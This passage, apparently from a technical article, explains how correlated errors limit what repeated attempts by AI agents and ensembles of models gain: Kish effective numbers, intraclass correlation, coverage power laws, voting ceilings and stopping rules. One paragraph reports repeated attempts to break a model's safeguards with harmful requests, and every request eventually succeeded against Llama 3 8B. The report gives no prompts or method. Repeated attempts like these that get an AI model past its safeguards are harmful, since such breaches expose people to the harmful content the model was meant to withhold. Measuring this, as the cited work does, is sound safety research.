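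Unequal accuracy is only part of the explanation. Kuncheva and Whitaker also listed every way in which three classifiers could each get exactly 18 of 30 objects right. In one of these arrangements, the average φ is −0.06, so the errors overlap slightly less than expected by chance, but the majority vote is right on only 17 objects, one fewer than each classifier alone.

*A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) states a later result that helps explain this. For a choice between two options, the error of a majority vote equals the members' average error, minus "good" diversity, plus "bad" diversity. Good diversity is the share of all votes that are wrong but overruled by a correct majority, and bad diversity is the share that are correct but overruled by a wrong one. In the 30-object example, the members make 12 errors on average. Good diversity removes 3⅓ of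 them and bad diversity adds 4⅓, which leaves 13. Disagreement measures count both kinds alike, so they can't be used to predict whether a vote will help.

Correcting φ for accuracy improves it as a predictor, but not reliably. Ali tested how well raw and corrected φ predict the gain from combining two models when the weaker one gets 40% of the vote and the stronger one 60%. Across 45 pairs of open-weight models answering 3,000 science questions, raw φ explained almost none of the variation in gain, while corrected φ explained 67%. Corrected φ explained only 18% on a smaller set of science questions and 8% on a set of digital-forensics tasks carried out by agents.

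### Traps in the data

**Mislabelled items** look like shared failures, because the wrong answer key marks every agent that solves them correctly as failing. If A and B had correctly solved five of the 15 tasks that they both "failed", their true φ would be 0.29 instead of 0.38. The distortion grows as agents improve. If 1% of a benchmark's items are mislabelled and two agents fail independently on 1% of the others, their measured φ is about 0.5, all of it due to the answer key.

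A paper by Chen, published in June 2026, reported that 67 models had all failed the same 17 of 330 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, and it based much of its argument about shared failure on them. In September, a correction on the project's website, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), traced 16 of the 17 to grading defects and the last to a truncated answer, leaving no problem that every model failed. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, had found a similar pattern on MMLU-Pro, where at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer to seven questions. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Items that every agent fails are usually few enough for a person to read them all, which is worth doing before drawing conclusions from them.

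Overlap is hard to measure on saturated benchmarks, where few errors are left. If two agents each fail on three of 100 tasks, φ is −0.03 if they share no failures, 0.31 if they share one and 0.66 if they share two. Agents A and B have more failures, 25 and 30, but a standard approximation still gives a 95% confidence interval for φ of about 0.2 to 0.6. Klein and colleagues found in simulations that the interval for κ was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. When accuracy is close to perfect, small samples also tend to underestimate κ, because κ is 0 whenever one of the two agents happens to make no errors.

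A multiple-choice format can force wrong answers to coincide. If two agents choose at random among the wrong options of a question with k options, they match with probability 1/(k − 1), which is 11% with ten options, 33% with four and 100% with two. A figure such as the 87% for Colombian law therefore has to be compared with the chance rate for the number of options.

The multiple-choice format can also hide shared failures, since in a large group at least one model will probably guess right. Chen gave a group of models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. Without options, all the models failed the same ten questions, but with options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. However, language models graded the free-form answers, and given the MATH-500 correction, those ten failures need checking too.

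Thirty models form 4,060 teams of three, and each model belongs to 406 of them. One unusual model can therefore affect hundreds of data points, and a significance test that treats the teams as independent will greatly overstate the certainty of the results. Kim therefore reports no such tests and instead checks how the results change when models are left out. Chen studied 455 teams of three drawn from 15 models and estimated that voting helped more when the members' errors were less correlated. Treating the teams as independent made the confidence interval about three times too narrow, and the corrected interval included zero.

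## How many independent attempts are N correlated ones worth?

Researchers convert error correlations into an effective number of attempts, the number of independent attempts that would carry as much information as the N correlated ones. This number depends on what the information is about, and the most widely used formula is for an average. The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish's textbook *Survey Sampling* (1965) dealt with a similar problem. A pollster who interviews five members of one household learns less about the population than one who interviews five strangers, because people who live together tend to give similar answers.

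### From a correlation to a count

Suppose each of N attempts has the result 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and each succeeds with probability s. A single result then has variance s(1 − s). The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. Here there are N variances of s(1 − s) and N(N − 1) covariances of ρs(1 − s), so the number of correct attempts, K, has variance

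Var(K) = Ns(1 − s) + N(N − 1)ρs(1 − s) = Ns(1 − s)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is Kish's design effect, which shows how much correlation inflates the variance. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average result K/N, which is s(1 − s)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N. The average of n independent attempts has variance s(1 − s)/n. The two are equal when n is

N_eff = N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If ρ is positive, N_eff approaches 1/ρ as N grows and never exceeds it.

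| | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 20 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| ρ = 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| ρ = 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

At ρ = 0.4, the second attempt adds 0.4 of an independent attempt, and the next eighteen together add only 0.9. Bay and Yearick point out that the formula still holds when some pairs are more correlated than others, provided that ρ is the mean pairwise correlation and all attempts have the same success rate.

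In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli counted a judgment as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses language models to check product labels for online shops, 21 judges with a mean error correlation of 0.36 were worth about 2.6 independent ones.

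Kohli also concludes from the ceiling 1/ρ that no panel of current models can exceed about 2.6 effective votes. That is true only if new members are as strongly correlated with the panel as the existing members are with each other. Adding a model whose errors are less correlated lowers the mean correlation and raises the ceiling.

### What dependent experts are worth to a decision maker

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached the same formula through decision theory. In their model, experts estimate an unknown quantity, such as next year's sales, and their errors have a joint normal distribution. A decision maker who combines the estimates is left with some uncertainty, and Clemen and Winkler calculated how many independent experts would leave the same amount. For J equally accurate experts whose errors all have pairwise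 correlation ρ, that number is J/[1 + (J − 1)ρ].

Clemen and Winkler also link precision to the value of information, meaning how much the information can be expected to improve a decision. Suppose each expert is typically off by 10%. If the experts were independent, averaging enough of them would make the error as small as desired. With ρ = 0.4, the typical error of the average never falls below 10% × √0.4, or 6.3%. Clemen and Winkler found that the value of each further source can fall very quickly, and that even an unlimited number of dependent sources can be worth considerably less than perfect information. If each attempt takes the same amount of resources, it is therefore better to stop early.

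Clemen and Winkler's model also allows for experts of unequal accuracy, whose estimates the decision maker weights optimally. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, showed that in this case the formula breaks down when the experts' errors become almost perfectly dependent. Suppose a second expert always makes the same error as the first, but twice as large. If the first is too high by 3, the second is too high by 6. Doubling the first estimate and subtracting the second then gives exactly the right value, so two perfectly correlated experts would be worth infinitely many independent ones.

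In practice, nobody knows the pattern of errors that precisely. Kohli tried weighting the nine judges' votes by their error correlations, which beat a majority vote on one dataset and did worse on another. Still, the example shows that the Kish number is a limit on equally weighted averages, not on every way of combining results. So the formula alone doesn't prove Kohli's claim that no weighting could extract a third independent vote from about 2.2 effective ones.

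Human experts are often strongly correlated too. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, trace this largely to correlations among the cues experts use. They describe a study in which 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising sales from the same five pieces of information. The mean correlation between their forecasts was 0.60, for which the formula gives 1.6. Forecasts also correlate when they are all accurate, so this number should be interpreted with care. Broomell and Budescu explain that Hogarth derived an equivalent formula in 1978 for correlations between opinions. There, 1.6 is the factor by which averaging raises the squared correlation between forecast and outcome. Hogarth also showed that a new expert who lowers the group's mean correlation can be a better addition than one with the best individual record.

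### Intraclass correlation

For repeated attempts by one agent, ρ follows from how much the success rate θ varies between tasks. Let s be the mean of θ. By the same argument as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, the covariance of two attempts at the same task is the variance of θ. Dividing it by the variance of a single result gives the correlation

ρ = Var(θ)/[s(1 − s)].

Statisticians call this the intraclass correlation. For the half-easy, half-hard agent, it is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64.

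For estimating the agent's average success rate, ten attempts at one of these tasks are worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.64), or about 1.5, independent attempts, each at a different task. No number of attempts at one task is worth more than 1.6. For estimating θ for that particular task, however, the ten attempts are worth ten, because they are independent given the task.

To measure an average, it is therefore better to spend money on new tasks than on repeats. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a budget of 400 runs, where results vary five times as much between tasks as within them. Four attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% smaller than forty attempts at each of ten tasks. Ignoring the correlation also makes results look too certain. Bay and Yearick calculate that with 256 attempts per problem and ρ = 0.5, error margins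 that assume independent attempts would be about eleven times too narrow.

Mustahsan and colleagues measured the intraclass correlation of search agents on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. GPT-5 with web search, which is much weaker than the models of December 2026, had values between 0.63 and 0.77 on the three difficulty levels. They treat high values as a sign of reliability, because an agent that consistently succeeds or fails on each task is predictable. But this consistency also means that another attempt at a failed task is less likely to succeed.

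### Estimating it from a log

Estimating an intraclass correlation requires at least two attempts per task. Suppose a log contains ten tasks with four attempts each.

| Number of tasks | Correct attempts per task |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4 of 4 |
| 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 3 | 0 of 4 |

The overall success rate is 20/40, or 0.5. The tasks' observed success rates are 1, 0.5 and 0, and their variance is 0.15. The formula then gives 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. This is too high because observed rates vary partly by luck. Even if all ten tasks had the same θ, four attempts at each would produce different numbers of successes.

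The standard correction, a form of analysis of variance, compares the variation between tasks with the variation within them:

- The between-task mean square, B, is the sum of the squared distances of the task rates from 0.5, multiplied by the four attempts and divided by one less than the number of tasks: 4 × 1.5/9 = 0.667.
- The within-task mean square, W, is the sum of the squared distances of individual results from their own task's rate, divided by the number of attempts minus the number of tasks: 4/30 = 0.133.

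The estimate for four attempts per task is

ρ = (B − W)/(B + 3W) = 0.533/1.067 = 0.5.

If θ were the same for all tasks, B and W would be about equal and the estimate of ρ would be close to zero. With ρ = 0.5, four attempts are worth 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent ones.

An analyst can measure the uncertainty in this estimate by drawing ten tasks at random from the log, with repeats allowed, keeping all four results for each, and recalculating ρ. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the ρ values form an interval. For this log it runs from about 0.08 to 0.88, so the four attempts could be worth anything from 1.1 to 3.3 independent ones. The analyst has to resample whole tasks because the main uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the log.

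More attempts per task don't remove that uncertainty. Bay and Yearick analysed logs with 10,000 attempts per school mathematics problem. Their interval was 0.40 to 0.54 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which succeeded on 77% of attempts. It was wider, 0.24 to 0.54, for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which succeeded on 93%, so its logs contained fewer failures to learn from.

Too few attempts per task can also bias the estimate if the analyst doesn't correct for chance variation. For GPT-4o with search on GAIA's hardest level, Mustahsan and colleagues estimated an intraclass correlation of 0.43 from two attempts per question, but 0.30 from 64. Their formula treats all variation in observed success rates as variation in difficulty, so it overstates the correlation most when there are few attempts per question.

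For different agents, the analyst replaces the intraclass correlation with the mean of the pairwise φ correlations and again resamples tasks. Kohli did this with 1,000 items and got an interval of 2.07 to 2.31 for the nine judges. The interval applies only to those judges and that kind of item, and another panel could fall well outside it.

### Counting with eigenvalues

An error correlation matrix lists the correlation between the errors of every pair of agents, with 1s on the diagonal. Its eigenvalues divide the total variation in the errors among N uncorrelated patterns, and they always add up to N. If the errors are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1, and if the agents always fail together, one eigenvalue is N and the others are 0. Dividing N by the largest eigenvalue therefore gives another effective number of independent attempts, which ranges from N in the first case to 1 in the second.

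This number equals Kish's if all pairs are equally correlated, and otherwise it is never larger. For Kohli's judges, the largest eigenvalue was 4.17, which gives 9/4.17 = 2.16, almost the same as 2.18. Kohli takes this to confirm that treating the pairs as equally correlated introduced little error.

The eigenvalue count and the Kish number can differ more when a group contains near-duplicates. Suppose five of six agents always fail on the same tasks, and the sixth agent's errors are uncorrelated with theirs. The eigenvalues are 5, 1 and four zeros, so the eigenvalue count is 6/5 = 1.2. The mean correlation is 2/3, so the Kish number is 1.4. Both are below 2, the number of different failure patterns in the group.

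### Counting distinct answers

Other effective numbers count the variety of the answers themselves. Suppose ten attempts at a problem produce four different answers, which appear five times, three times, once and once. The shares p are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Ecologists, who use the same methods to count species, have two common ways to give rare answers less weight:

- The entropy count, exp(−Σp ln p), gives 3.2 answers.
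- The inverse-Simpson count, 1/Σp², gives 2.8. It is the reciprocal of the probability that two answers drawn at random, with replacement, are the same.

Bay and Yearick calculated the inverse-Simpson count of answers across the 256 attempts that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct made at each competition problem. The median count was about thirteen per problem. The count does not measure correctness. If ten attempts all give the same answer, the count is 1 whether that answer is right or wrong.

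Programs and designs are rarely identical, so counting exact matches would make almost every attempt look distinct. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) replaces exact matching with a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair of outputs. It divides the matrix of similarities by the number of outputs, so that the eigenvalues sum to 1, and then applies the entropy formula to them. The score is 1 if all N outputs are identical and N if every pair of different outputs has a similarity of 0. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the method to a family of counts, including one that corresponds to inverse-Simpson.

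The result depends on the similarity function, which the user chooses. *One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) compared screenshots of 73 websites that students had made for different businesses with the AI tool Lovable. The sites amounted to roughly a dozen distinct designs by a score from the Vendi family. Sorting the same sites into clusters gave six in the main analysis and between three and twelve with other settings. Two programs can also look very different yet fail on the same inputs, as the coding agents' missile-defence programs did, so a high Vendi score for the code is only weak evidence that the errors are uncorrelated.

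### One panel with three effective numbers

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) calculated several effective numbers for one panel of 32 models. The models answered three sets of questions about language, and 100 people also answered each question.

| What the effective number describes | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong errors, judged by the people's most common answer | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
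| How closely the panel's mix of answers matches the people's | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| How varied the models' deviations from the people's answers are | 4.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The top row uses correlations between errors. The other two rows give the number of randomly drawn human answers per question that would match the panel in accuracy or variety. For the middle row, Li and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 human answers.

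More variety doesn't guarantee a better average. Li and colleagues construct a case with four equally accurate judges. In the first version, the judges form two pairs of exact copies, and the pairs are uncorrelated with each other. In the second, any two judges have a correlation of 0.5. The measure of variety, which uses squared correlations, is higher in the second version, at 2.3 instead of 2. But the squared error of the judges' average is also 25% higher, and the Kish number is lower, at 1.6 instead of 2.

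### What the Kish number can't predict

The Kish number measures the precision of an average, not coverage (how often at least one attempt succeeds) or the accuracy of a vote. In the half-easy, half-hard example, sixty attempts have a Kish number of 1.5, so they are worth 1.5 independent attempts for estimating an average. They are worth about ten for coverage, but only one for a majority vote between two options, because the vote is no more accurate than a single attempt.

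Two groups of attempts can have the same success rate and correlation but very different co-failure rates. Suppose agents P and Q each make ten attempts at every task.

| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate θ on 61% of tasks | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Success rate θ on the other 39% | 0 | 1 |
| Mean success rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Kish number for ten attempts | 1.5 | 1.5 |
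| All ten attempts fail | 39% of tasks | 8% of tasks |
| A very large two-option vote is right | 61% of tasks | 39% of tasks |

With a verifier, Q is much better than P to run ten times, because it has some chance on every task, while P has none on 39% of them. For a vote between two options, P is better, because it is right more than half the time on most tasks. Neither the mean nor the correlation distinguishes the two agents. Predicting coverage requires knowing how many tasks have a θ at or near zero, and predicting a two-option vote requires knowing how many have a θ above one half.

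## What do extra attempts still gain when failures coincide?

People use repeated attempts to estimate an agent's accuracy, to find one correct result that a verifier can recognise, and to choose an answer by vote. Differences in difficulty between tasks limit all three uses. When estimating an average over tasks, the effective number of independent attempts per task cannot exceed the Kish ceiling of 1/ρ. Coverage has no such ceiling and keeps rising as long as some unsolved tasks are solvable, although more and more slowly. Voting accuracy levels off and sometimes falls.

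### Why coverage falls short of the formula

The formula 1 − (1 − s)^N uses only the average success rate s. If θ varies between tasks, true coverage is always lower for two or more attempts. To see why, plot (1 − θ)^N against θ. The curve bends upwards, so it never drops below its tangent at θ = s:

(1 − θ)^N ≥ (1 − s)^N − N(1 − s)^(N−1) × (θ − s).

Averaging over all tasks removes the last term, because θ − s averages to zero. This leaves

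E[(1 − θ)^N] ≥ (1 − s)^N,

which is a case of Jensen's inequality. The left side is the true co-failure rate and the right side is the rate that independence across tasks predicts. They are equal only if every task has the same θ.

Calculating the shortfall requires a distribution for θ. A common choice is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(α−1)(1 − θ)^(β−1). Its mean is s = α/(α + β), and the intraclass correlation is ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). The number of successes per task then follows a beta-binomial distribution.

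Under this model, an agent that has failed a task k times fails the next attempt with probability (β + k)/(α + β + k). This probability rises with k. Multiplying the probabilities for k = 0 to N − 1 gives the co-failure rate:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1).

For large k, each factor is close to 1 − α/k. The sum of 1/k up to N grows like ln N, so the product shrinks like e^(−α ln N), which equals N^(−α). This power law falls much more slowly than the exponential (1 − s)^N.

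Each halving of the co-failure rate takes a fixed number of additional attempts under independence, but under the power law it requires multiplying the total number of attempts by 2^(1/α). With α = β = ½, for example, the agent succeeds half the time, and each halving takes four times as many attempts. All attempts fail on 17.6% of tasks after ten attempts, 8.9% after 40 and 4.5% after 160.

The half-easy, half-hard agent from the earlier sections also has a co-failure rate of about 17% after ten attempts, but it falls to 0.7% after 40. Its θ is never below 0.1, whereas the beta distribution includes tasks with θ arbitrarily close to zero. Those tasks determine how coverage grows over many attempts.

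### Where the power law comes from

Researchers saw the power law in data before they could explain it. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models that are now obsolete up to 10,000 attempts at mathematics and programming problems. Coverage kept rising with more attempts, and in most cases its logarithm closely followed a power law in the number of attempts. They also ran a coding agent with the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 times on each issue in SWE-bench Lite. The agent solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. But on one set of programming problems, eight models from the Pythia family solved nothing even with 10,000 attempts.

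In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the power law is puzzling because the probability that all N attempts fail on a single task is (1 − θ)^N, which falls exponentially. The data showed this exponential fall on individual problems. The power law comes from the mix of tasks. After N attempts, the unsolved tasks are mostly those with θ below about 1/N, so the co-failure rate depends on how many such tasks there are. If the share of tasks with θ below x shrinks like x^b as x approaches zero, the co-failure rate falls like N^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues proved this and, under mild conditions, the converse.

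The theory also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in another set of logs. Researchers had repeatedly tried to make models comply with 159 harmful requests, so a "success" here was a breach of the model's safeguards. Every request succeeded against Llama 3 8B within the budget. Because there was no tail of nearly impossible requests, the share that the model withstood fell faster than any power law.

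*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) estimates an exponent of 0.12 for the SWE-bench Lite log. At that exponent, halving the unsolved share takes about 320 times as many attempts (2^(1/0.12)). This fits the original result, in which 250 attempts cut the unsolved share from 84% to 44%. If the trend continued, the next halving would take about 80,000 attempts per issue. If attempts were independent, an agent with the same initial success rate would halve the unsolved share every four attempts.

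### Coverage of current agents

Recent agents show the same shortfall. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) asked 11 agents to find and repair security flaws planted in 250 real code repositories. Each agent made four isolated attempts at each task, and hidden tests checked the repairs. The table compares measured coverage with the predictions of the independence formula and of a beta-binomial model fitted to each agent's average success rate and the share of tasks it solved all four times.

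| Agent | Solved in one attempt | At least once in four, independence | At least once in four, beta-binomial | At least once in four, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 98.8% | 80.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 98.4% | 72.9% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 96.8% | 77.4% | 73.6% |

The beta-binomial predictions are far closer but slightly too high, possibly because some tasks have a θ of exactly zero, which a beta distribution doesn't allow for. For example, the benchmark counts an attempt as failed if the provider's safety filter blocks it, so θ is zero for any task the filter always blocks, however skilled the agent is.

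Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have similar average success rates, but Opus gains more from retries. Opus had both successes and failures on 66 tasks, compared with 44 for Astra. The fitted values of α are about 0.35 for Opus and 0.17 for Astra. Nobody has tested whether the fits hold well beyond four attempts. If they do, halving the number of unsolved tasks would take about seven times as many attempts for Opus and nearly sixty times as many for Astra.

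Retries can also make a cheap model competitive. Four attempts with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost about $0.16 per task and solved more tasks than a single $1.85 attempt with Opus. But this requires a verifier, and developers looking for unknown flaws in their own code don't have tests for those flaws.

### The limit of a vote

As an agent makes more attempts at a task, a plurality vote settles on the agent's most common answer, by the same law of large numbers that underlies Condorcet's theorem. The accuracy of a large vote is therefore the share of tasks on which the most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling.

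On tasks where the most common answer is wrong, adding votes lowers accuracy. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a fact-checking test, in which GPT-3.5 chose the correct verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time. A vote of 25 attempts would be right only about 12% of the time.

If a benchmark contains both kinds of task, accuracy can rise with the first few votes and then fall. Suppose each question has two options, and an agent has θ = 0.85 on half of the questions and θ = 0.4 on the rest. A single attempt is right 62.5% of the time, a vote of three is right 64.6% of the time, and a vote of 101 is right only 51% of the time. Accuracy on the easy questions nears its maximum after a few votes, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling as more votes are added.

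Chen and colleagues derive the best number of votes for such a mixture. If a share a of the questions has success rate p₁, above one half, and the rest have success rate p₂, below one half, the best number is about

2 ln[(a/(1 − a)) × (2p₁ − 1)/(1 − 2p₂)] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂)/(p₁(1 − p₁))].

The formula gives 4.0 for the example, and votes of three and five do almost equally well. It applies if p₁ + p₂ is greater than 1 and a is large enough for the first extra votes to help. The paper's printed condition on a is reversed. With GPT-3.5, accuracy on 500 fact-checking questions did rise and then fall as the number of votes grew from 2 to 1,000.

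### How scattered errors help a vote

A plurality vote can be much more accurate when the wrong answers are scattered. In *From Discovery to Decision*, Li and Li (2026) give an example where each attempt has a 30% chance of being correct, a 10% chance of giving no answer, and is otherwise wrong. A vote among 16 attempts is right 7.4% of the time if all the wrong attempts give the same answer, and 88.7% of the time if they are spread evenly over 32 wrong answers. Coverage is the same in both cases. Li and Li also prove that merging different wrong answers into one can never help the vote, because the merged answer gets at least as many votes as each of the originals.

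The log of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that Bay and Yearick analysed shows both the benefit of scattered errors and the limit of voting. About 27% of the model's single attempts at the MATH-500 problems were correct. Its θ was above one half on only 20% of the problems, but the correct answer was the most common one on 45%. Voting accuracy reached that level after about 64 of the 256 attempts per problem and then hardly changed, while coverage rose to 88%. On 43% of the problems, therefore, the model produced the correct answer at least once, but it wasn't the most common answer.

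This gap arises because the answers were concentrated, with an effective number of about 13 for a typical problem, and the most common answer was wrong on many problems. Dependence between attempts doesn't explain it, since attempts at a given problem were practically uncorrelated.

Larger models from the same period had a similar gap. Brown and colleagues raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on competition mathematics from 82.9% to 98.4% by going from 100 to 10,000 attempts. Over the same range, the best improvement from voting or a learned scoring model was from 40.5% to 41.4%. In data from Llama-3-70B, Li and Li found that coverage rose from 80.0% to 95.2% between 16 and 1,024 attempts, while the accuracy of voting stayed near 60%.

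Li and Li's own experiments used small versions of newer models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. When the correct answer appeared among 16 attempts, the vote still went to a wrong one in 2% to 46% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. All these voting figures therefore come from old or small models. A stronger model should have a higher limit, but its votes will still converge on its most common answer.

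Making single attempts more accurate doesn't always improve a vote either. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, studied power sampling, a method that shifts probability toward a model's most likely chains of reasoning. Suppose three chains with probability 10% each lead to the correct answer, one chain with probability 20% leads to a wrong answer, and fifty chains with probability 1% each lead to other wrong answers. Squaring all the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 raises the correct answer from 30% to 40%, but it also raises the leading wrong answer from 20% to 53%, so the wrong answer wins the vote. Power sampling lowered the accuracy of an eight-attempt vote in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 18.5 percentage points.

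### When to stop

Bay and Yearick recommend stopping at about 1/ρ attempts per task when estimating accuracy. At ρ = 0.5, two attempts provide two thirds of the information that unlimited attempts at the same task would.

More repeats are worthwhile when comparing two agents on a fixed set of tasks, because both agents face the same difficulties. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in which detecting an improvement of two percentage points takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark and detecting one point takes about 36.

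When the goal is to find a correct result and a reliable verifier is available, it makes sense to stop when the next attempt costs more than its chance of success is worth. In the beta-binomial model, that chance is α/(α + β + n) after n failures. In the models fitted to the agents in *CWE-bench*, a fifth attempt at a task that is still unsolved has about an 8% chance of success for Opus and 4% for Astra. At average prices, each task solved on the fifth attempt would cost about $24 with Opus and $96 with Astra, compared with about $3 and $6 on the first.

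Meir and colleagues prove that when many tasks share one budget, and nothing is known about their difficulty beyond the results of earlier attempts, the best policy is to try every task once, set aside the solved ones, and repeat with the rest. Each failure is evidence that a task is hard, so the next attempt should go to a task that has failed less often. In the SWE-bench Lite log, this policy took 536 attempts to solve 20% of the issues, while a policy that stays with each issue until it is solved took 13,044. The comparison is extreme because a single unsolvable issue can use up the second policy's whole budget.

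Extra attempts gain less when the verifier is unreliable, because each wrong attempt is another chance for the verifier to accept a wrong answer. Meir and colleagues simulated a verifier that accepts 25% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones. On 500 multiple-choice questions, the share with a correct accepted answer stopped rising at 63.1%, whereas a perfect verifier reached 87.0% with the same budget.

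**Choosing by vote.** A vote can stop early without changing the result once no other answer can catch up. If seven of the first 12 attempts agree and no other answer has more than two votes, the last four of 16 planned attempts can't change the winner. Li and Li found that this rule saves 28% to 30% of the attempts in a vote of 16.

Stopping earlier means accepting a small risk. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes a rule by Aggarwal and colleagues that looks only at the two leading answers. If they have v₁ and v₂ votes, the rule models the leader's long-run share of their combined votes as a beta distribution with parameters v₁ + 1 and v₂ + 1. It stops sampling when the probability that this share is above one half passes a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 95%, a lead of four votes to none is enough (97%), five to one is not (94%), and six to one is (96%). *Optimal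 Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) refines this approach by using prior knowledge of how answers are usually distributed.

All these rules are designed to find the agent's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. *Best-of-∞* (2025) proves that an adaptive rule can find it with a probability as close to 1 as desired, given a high enough limit on attempts, but that doesn't help on a task where the most common answer is wrong. To find out how often that happens, developers need a sample of tasks with known answers and perhaps a few dozen attempts at each. If the most common answer is right on 60% of the sample, a larger vote won't raise the agent's accuracy much above 60% on similar tasks.

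## How different are repeated attempts by the same model?

Coverage and votes both depend on how a model's attempts differ. Those differences begin with single tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model writes one at a time. The model scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random.

### Temperature, top-p and seeds

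The temperature T controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

This amounts to raising the probabilities at T = 1 to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. Another common setting, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. The table shows both settings applied to a choice among four tokens.

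| | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 80% | 96.2% | 59.0% | 84.2% |
| Token B | 15% | 3.4% | 25.6% | 15.8% |
| Token C | 4.99% | 0.4% | 14.7% | 0 |
| Token D | 0.01% | almost 0 | 0.7% | 0 |

A random seed is a number that fixes the sequence of draws, so attempts with different seeds usually differ. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the token with the highest score, so the seed should no longer matter. In practice, the scores vary slightly because rounding depends on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing, which can flip the choice between two nearly tied tokens. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the coding model DeepSWE-preview typically first differed at token position 5 with a temperature of 1, and at position 56 with a temperature of zero.

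Agents also depend on the world outside the model. A search engine may return different pages on different runs, a busy service may refuse requests, and a command may finish just before or just after a time limit.

### What a higher temperature can and cannot do

A higher temperature makes attempts look more varied but not more independent. Fresh attempts at one task are already independent given that task, so the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds (coverage) is 1 − (1 − θ)^N, where θ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Temperature affects coverage only by changing θ. Jeong (2026) points out in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* that the best temperature for a single task therefore doesn't depend on the number of attempts.

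A higher temperature raises θ if the correct answers are among the model's less likely outputs, and lowers it if they are already the most likely ones. Raising the temperature also makes slips more common in the rest of the answer. Suppose a model has two options at each point. It starts with an unusual but correct approach once in 1,000 attempts, and then has to write 1,000 tokens with a 0.01% chance of a fatal slip at each. At T = 1, it finishes without a slip 90% of the time. Raising T to 1.5 makes the unusual start ten times as likely but cuts the chance of finishing to 12%, so the chance of a correct answer by this route rises only from 0.09% to 0.12%. If the approach had a probability of one in a billion at T = 1, raising T to 1.5 would increase that to one in a million, which is still too rare to find in any realistic number of attempts.

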